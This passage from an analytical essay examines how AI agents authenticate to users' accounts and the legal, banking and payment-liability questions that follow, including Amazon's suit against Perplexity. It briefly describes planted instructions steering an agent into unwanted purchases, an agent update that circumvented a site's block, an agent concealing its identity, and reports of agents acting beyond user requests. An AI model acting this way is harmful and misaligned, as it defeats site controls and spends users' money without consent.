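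Access to the mailbox doesn't help an agent sign a mandate, which makes mandates a clear improvement on consent screens that an emailed code can unlock. That advantage would disappear if the courier let anyone with access to the mailbox reset the account and register a new passkey. Planted text could also still get the agent to take a harmful action that the mandate allows, such as moving the parcel to the wrong day.

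Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design or measured anything. Ganesan judges that it would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two, but all five involved coding agents or developers' credentials. Ganesan also expects people to tire of approval requests, and leaves open whether they would read them.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a small test website with separate logins for agents. The user assigned each agent one of three levels of trust. The most trusted agents got two-hour sessions, and the least trusted got five minutes. An agent with low trust could read the user's email address but not the phone number. The controls worked in all five trials of each condition. That is too few trials to say much about security, and nobody tried to mislead an agent that had permission,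 but the results show that an ordinary website can give agents their own logins and limits.

### An email address for the agent

A much simpler option already exists, which is to give the agent its own email address. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) presents this as a way to share specific messages with the agent without giving it the entire inbox. The user could forward the courier's dispatch email to give Muse the tracking number.

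If an agent has its own mailbox and the user links no other, the agent has no access to the user's old correspondence, bank codes or password resets. This protection doesn't depend on a filter recognizing those messages. Strangers who learn the agent's address can still send it malicious instructions, but its mailbox contains less private mail for them to steal.

The agent can't use its own address to log in to the user's existing accounts, because the courier will keep sending Anna's login codes to Anna. She could forward each code by hand, which is about as much work as typing it. She could also set up a rule that forwards only the courier's codes, as AWS has its customers do, although Meta's filter might remove them if it covers this mailbox too. Changing the courier account's address to the agent's would work, but the agent would then receive password resets as well. If the account has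 a stored card or anything else of value, that gives the agent more control than linking the inbox just to read codes was meant to give.

A separate identity is easier to use with new accounts. Nylas' developer guide *sign up for a service* describes an agent that registers at a website with its own address, receives the verification email and completes the sign-up without a human inbox. The user should know who runs that mailbox, because losing access to it could mean losing the accounts. A separate address also doesn't make the agent identifiable to a website, because it looks like any other email address.

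### Why agents still use the login page

Most of these methods require the courier to change something. Kim and Kim report from an earlier case study that most shopping sites gave agents no way to log in without a person and no way to follow limits set by the user. When a service has no public interface, Muse uses a browser and credentials supplied by the user, according to the technology site tbreak.

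Even tools built for AI models often lack OAuth. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Of these, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or similar long-lived tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. If developers building for agents mostly chose the easier method, a courier company with an adequate website is unlikely to add OAuth unprompted.

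A browser login works at most websites without changes, so makers have good reason to keep it as the fallback. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, the agent's browser would sign its requests so that the website could verify which company's agent is visiting. South compares the signature to a passport. The signature doesn't limit what the agent may do in Anna's account or show that Anna agreed to the visit.

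The login page also lets agents bypass narrower permissions offered elsewhere on the same site. A courier could build an interface that lets agents change only delivery dates, but this would protect Anna only if her agent had to use it. With a linked inbox, the agent could still request a login code and get access to her whole account.

The table compares the main ways in. Its last row follows Ganesan's design.

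| Method | Who sees the secret? | Limited to one site? | Limited to certain actions? | How long does it last? | How does the user revoke it? | Can the site tell an agent acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | User, mail provider, agent and usually its maker | Each code is, but the inbox receives codes from many sites | No | Minutes, though the session it opens lasts longer | Unlink the inbox to stop new logins, and sign out to end current ones | No, it can only guess from the device and network |
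| Saved session | The browser that holds the cookie, and anyone who copies it | Yes | Only where the site checks again | Minutes to months, depending on the site | Sign out at the site | Not from the cookie |
| Brokered login | Password manager and browser, but not the model | Yes, through the address check | No | Up to nine hours per approval for Claude on a Mac, plus the site's session | Refuse the next request and sign out | No |
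| OAuth grant | The application that holds the token | Yes, one service | Yes, as far as the scopes allow | Often until the user withdraws it | Remove the application in the service's settings | It sees the application, and the agent only if the token names it |
| Agent credential | Nobody, since the key stays in secure hardware | Yes, one key per site | Yes, through the mandate | Until the mandate expires, or one task in the cloud | Revoke the agent's key and keep the user's own login | Yes |

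## Whether websites, banks and the law accept the user's permission

Anna may want her agent to sign in to the courier's website, but the courier runs the site and can set terms that forbid it. If an agent buys something its user didn't want, payment law determines who bears the loss, and in the United States that is often the user.

### Terms on codes and automated access

The clause on account security is one of two parts of a site's terms that usually affect agents. Amazon's Conditions of Use, for instance, make customers responsible for keeping their password confidential and for what happens under their account. Banks tend to be stricter. Most banks' guidelines require people to log in to their own accounts, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report on agents in bank accounts (Mills, 2026). Where the terms forbid sharing one-time codes, an agent that enters an emailed code probably breaks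 them, because its maker usually receives the code too. A brokered login largely avoids that problem, but software still uses the account.

The other clause restricts automation. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent* quotes Amazon's ban on tools such as "data mining, robots". Site owners wrote such clauses largely to stop companies from copying their listings. It is arguable whether the clauses also cover software that makes a single purchase for one customer, but Amazon holds that its own does. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon began showing Muse users a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to.

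### Why sites refuse and why users object

Sites have good reasons to want to know who is using an account. Fraud checks depend on distinguishing the account holder from a stranger, and an undeclared agent on an unfamiliar computer looks much like a thief. When an agent orders the wrong goods, the shop handles the complaint and the return. MLex (2026) reported that Amazon told an appeals court in August 2026 that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. A shop can also choose its business partners. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

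Users argue that the site has already agreed to deal with them, and that how they operate it is up to them. Browsers, screen readers and password managers also help people operate websites, and people don't ask each site for permission to use them. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as the person directing it. It compared Amazon to a store that allows personal shoppers only if they work for the store, according to National Technology News' *Amazon Sends Cease And Desist To Perplexity*.

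A site that refuses agents can protect its revenue as well as its customers. Amazon complained that agents bypass the personalization on its shopping pages, though some customers might prefer to shop without it.

To my mind the sites' reasons support a duty on agents to identify themselves much better than they support a ban.

But a site that can recognize an agent can also block it. Perplexity declined to send a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognize and block its agent, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Companies have a reason to hide their agents as long as sites block the ones that identify themselves.

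### Amazon's suit over Comet

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon's lawyers sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued four days later.

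Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Comet's assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself and against Amazon's terms. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts while the case continued. The court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold eight days later.

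On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the help of a tool. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

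Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin, Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon means the statement that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, it is disputing the fact on which the ruling rested.

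The August ruling may not help agents that run in the cloud. Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers, so Meta's machines communicate with the shop directly. Cooley warns that agents that don't use the user's computer as a relay carry more legal risk. An agent in the user's everyday browser therefore carries less legal risk, even though it can often reach more of the user's accounts.

### What authorization means under the CFAA

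The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or going beyond the access one has. A company that sues under the provision Amazon used must also show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not when they look at permitted information for a bad reason.

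Anna can enter her own courier account, but her permission may not be enough to let someone else enter it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. The Ninth Circuit held that the company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

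The August ruling didn't change this principle. Because the judges found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, they didn't have to decide whose permission counted. According to a report on Stockopedia, one judge had suggested at the hearing that the user might instead be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself.

If the user counts as the one accessing the site, the user may be breaking the rules. The judges rejected Amazon's theory partly because they worried it could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI browser. But they noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Shops have little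 to gain from suing their customers, so they seem much more likely to block the agent or close the account.

A contract claim against a company can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Amazon may find a contract claim harder to win against an agent's maker, because it would have to show that the maker, as well as the user, had accepted its terms, or find another legal basis.

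### What banks said in October 2026

On 22 October, Mills reported that major US banks were finding agents they had not approved in customers' accounts. The customer had usually given the agent permission and login details. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to take actions their users hadn't requested. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. A Chase spokesperson said customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

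The accounts of agents acting on their own come from unnamed insiders, and Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Banks told Mills that they often can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so an agent that looks rogue may be following a user's instruction. Still, that uncertainty gives banks good reason to be careful with transfers.

Citi said it doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can still give some approved providers read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account, and said it would keep its limits while it worked out who was liable for payments an AI had authorized.

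Banks also have money at stake. In *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, 张 draws partly on the Financial Times to describe banks' fear that agents will move idle deposits to accounts that pay more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profit. This suggests that banks would resist even a very safe agent if it moved savings efficiently, though their security concerns may still be valid.

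### A $500 mistake in the United States

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder printer ink, and it instead buys a $500 printer with a debit card saved with the shop. The user's bank has to apply Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts.

Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorized transfers, which it defines as transfers that someone else makes without actual authority and without any benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the official commentary, the exclusion applies even if the person exceeds their authority. For example, a consumer who lends a relative a debit card for groceries is also liable if the relative uses it to buy a television.

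The user will therefore probably have to pay the full $500. If the agent's maker counts as the person who received the means of access, the exclusion applies. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different law, the user made the purchase. The user could argue that they gave the agent only a shop login, not access to a bank account, but this is less convincing when the login is enough to charge the card. The user's best chance of getting the money back is to return the purchase under the shop's returns policy.

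If a thief had stolen the card and bought the same printer, the user would usually owe at most $50, as long as they reported the theft within two business days of discovering it. The bank can't raise that limit even if the customer was careless. The law therefore protects customers much better when their card is stolen than when their agent misunderstands a task.

The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud. But when a fraudster persuades a customer to send money, banks generally treat the payment as authorized. If a planted instruction makes an agent buy a $500 gift card for an attacker, the purchase falls between these two cases. The user can argue that the attacker in effect took over the card, while the bank can argue that the user's own agent paid.

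Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The cap doesn't apply if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority, so it may not cover purchases by an agent that the user sent shopping.

Companies can also settle the matter by contract. Robinhood's accounts for agents keep the agent's money separate, set limits and include a kill switch, but leave the risk with the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The separate balance at least limits how much the customer can lose.

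### The same purchase in the European Union

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The bank must check at least two independent factors of different kinds. For remote payments, a requirement called dynamic linking means the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee, and tie the authentication code to both.

Suppose the printer costs €500. At checkout, the bank's app shows that amount and the shop's name, and the user, who expected to pay about €50 for ink, can refuse. If they approve, the code works only for that amount and that shop, so it would fail if the agent or an attacker later changed the price to €600. An emailed login code isn't tied to an amount or a shop, so it works whether the session is used to buy ink or a printer.

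Dynamic linking protects the user only if the user is the one who approves. If the bank texts the code and the agent can read the phone's notifications, the agent could complete the payment itself. Banks can also skip the check for some payments, including certain low-risk ones of up to €500, so the payment for the printer might go through without the bank asking the user to approve it.

If the user disputes the payment, the main issue is whether they consented to it. A record that someone entered the correct code doesn't necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The user may have to cover up to €50 of the loss if someone misuses their card or login, and all of it if the user was grossly negligent with their security details. Letting an agent read payment codes when the bank's terms forbid it might count as gross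 negligence. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the user owes nothing for an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently.

The bank could reply that a user who sent an agent shopping had authorized its purchases. That argument is stronger for a printer than for a gift card that the agent sent to a stranger because of a planted instruction. Separately, EU consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. This right covers the printer but not a hotel room booked for particular dates.

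### New rules for banks and payments

US law gives consumers a right to share their bank data, but the details are unsettled. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share customers' data with companies the customers choose. Those companies would have needed new permission every year. Banks sued, and in 2025 the CFPB decided to reconsider the rule, including who may act as a consumer's representative. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while it does so. The 2024 rule covered access to data and didn't require banks to let an agent make payments.

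In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the current directive. The existing rules still apply because the new regulation has a long transition period. Under the agreement, banks would have to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. It is less clear that this would help someone whose agent was misled by a webpage.

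### The delegation rights proposal

The delegation right that Zhang and Xu propose would also stop a site from refusing an agent merely for being automated, provided the agent had its user's explicit, limited and revocable authorization and met verifiable requirements. These requirements include keeping auditable records, respecting rate limits, collecting little data and managing security risks. The site could still block agents that failed to meet them.

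One argument for limiting a website's power to block agents is that the threat of blocking can discourage investment, which economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose an agent's maker could spend $10 million on making it work well with a shop, which would create $16 million in value. Once the maker has spent the money, the shop can threaten to block the agent and demand half of that value. The maker would be left with $8 million, less than it spent, so it wouldn't invest.

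Giving users complete control would remove the threat, but an agent's maker would then spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm if the agent leaks data or overloads a site. Zhang and Xu model the bargaining between user, maker and site, and find that conditional access can work better than giving full control to either users or sites. The best arrangement depends on the setting. A site that holds a lot of data about other people, such as a social network, has a stronger claim to a veto than a shop. The simulations are illustrative and don't estimate the effects in any real dispute.

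The proposal would give makers a reason to identify their agents, since sites would no longer block compliant agents for doing so. But someone would have to write the requirements and check that agents meet them. Large companies could afford the process more easily than small ones, and sites might press for requirements that few agents could meet. Certification is also better evidence about a product in general than about how it will handle a particular task, so a certified agent could still make a mistake such as buying a printer when its user wanted ink.

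A site could also object that it should be free to choose whom it deals with, even when an agent is safe. This objection seems weaker for a bank or dominant shop, which customers can't easily avoid, than for a small business that would have to support software it never wanted.

The proposal doesn't protect agents that get around authentication, and it's unclear whether entering an emailed code counts as doing so. A user might argue that an agent passes the check by entering a genuine code, while a site might argue that the check was meant to confirm that a person was present. Both could claim that the proposal supports them unless the requirements make clear whether an agent may enter a code on its user's behalf.
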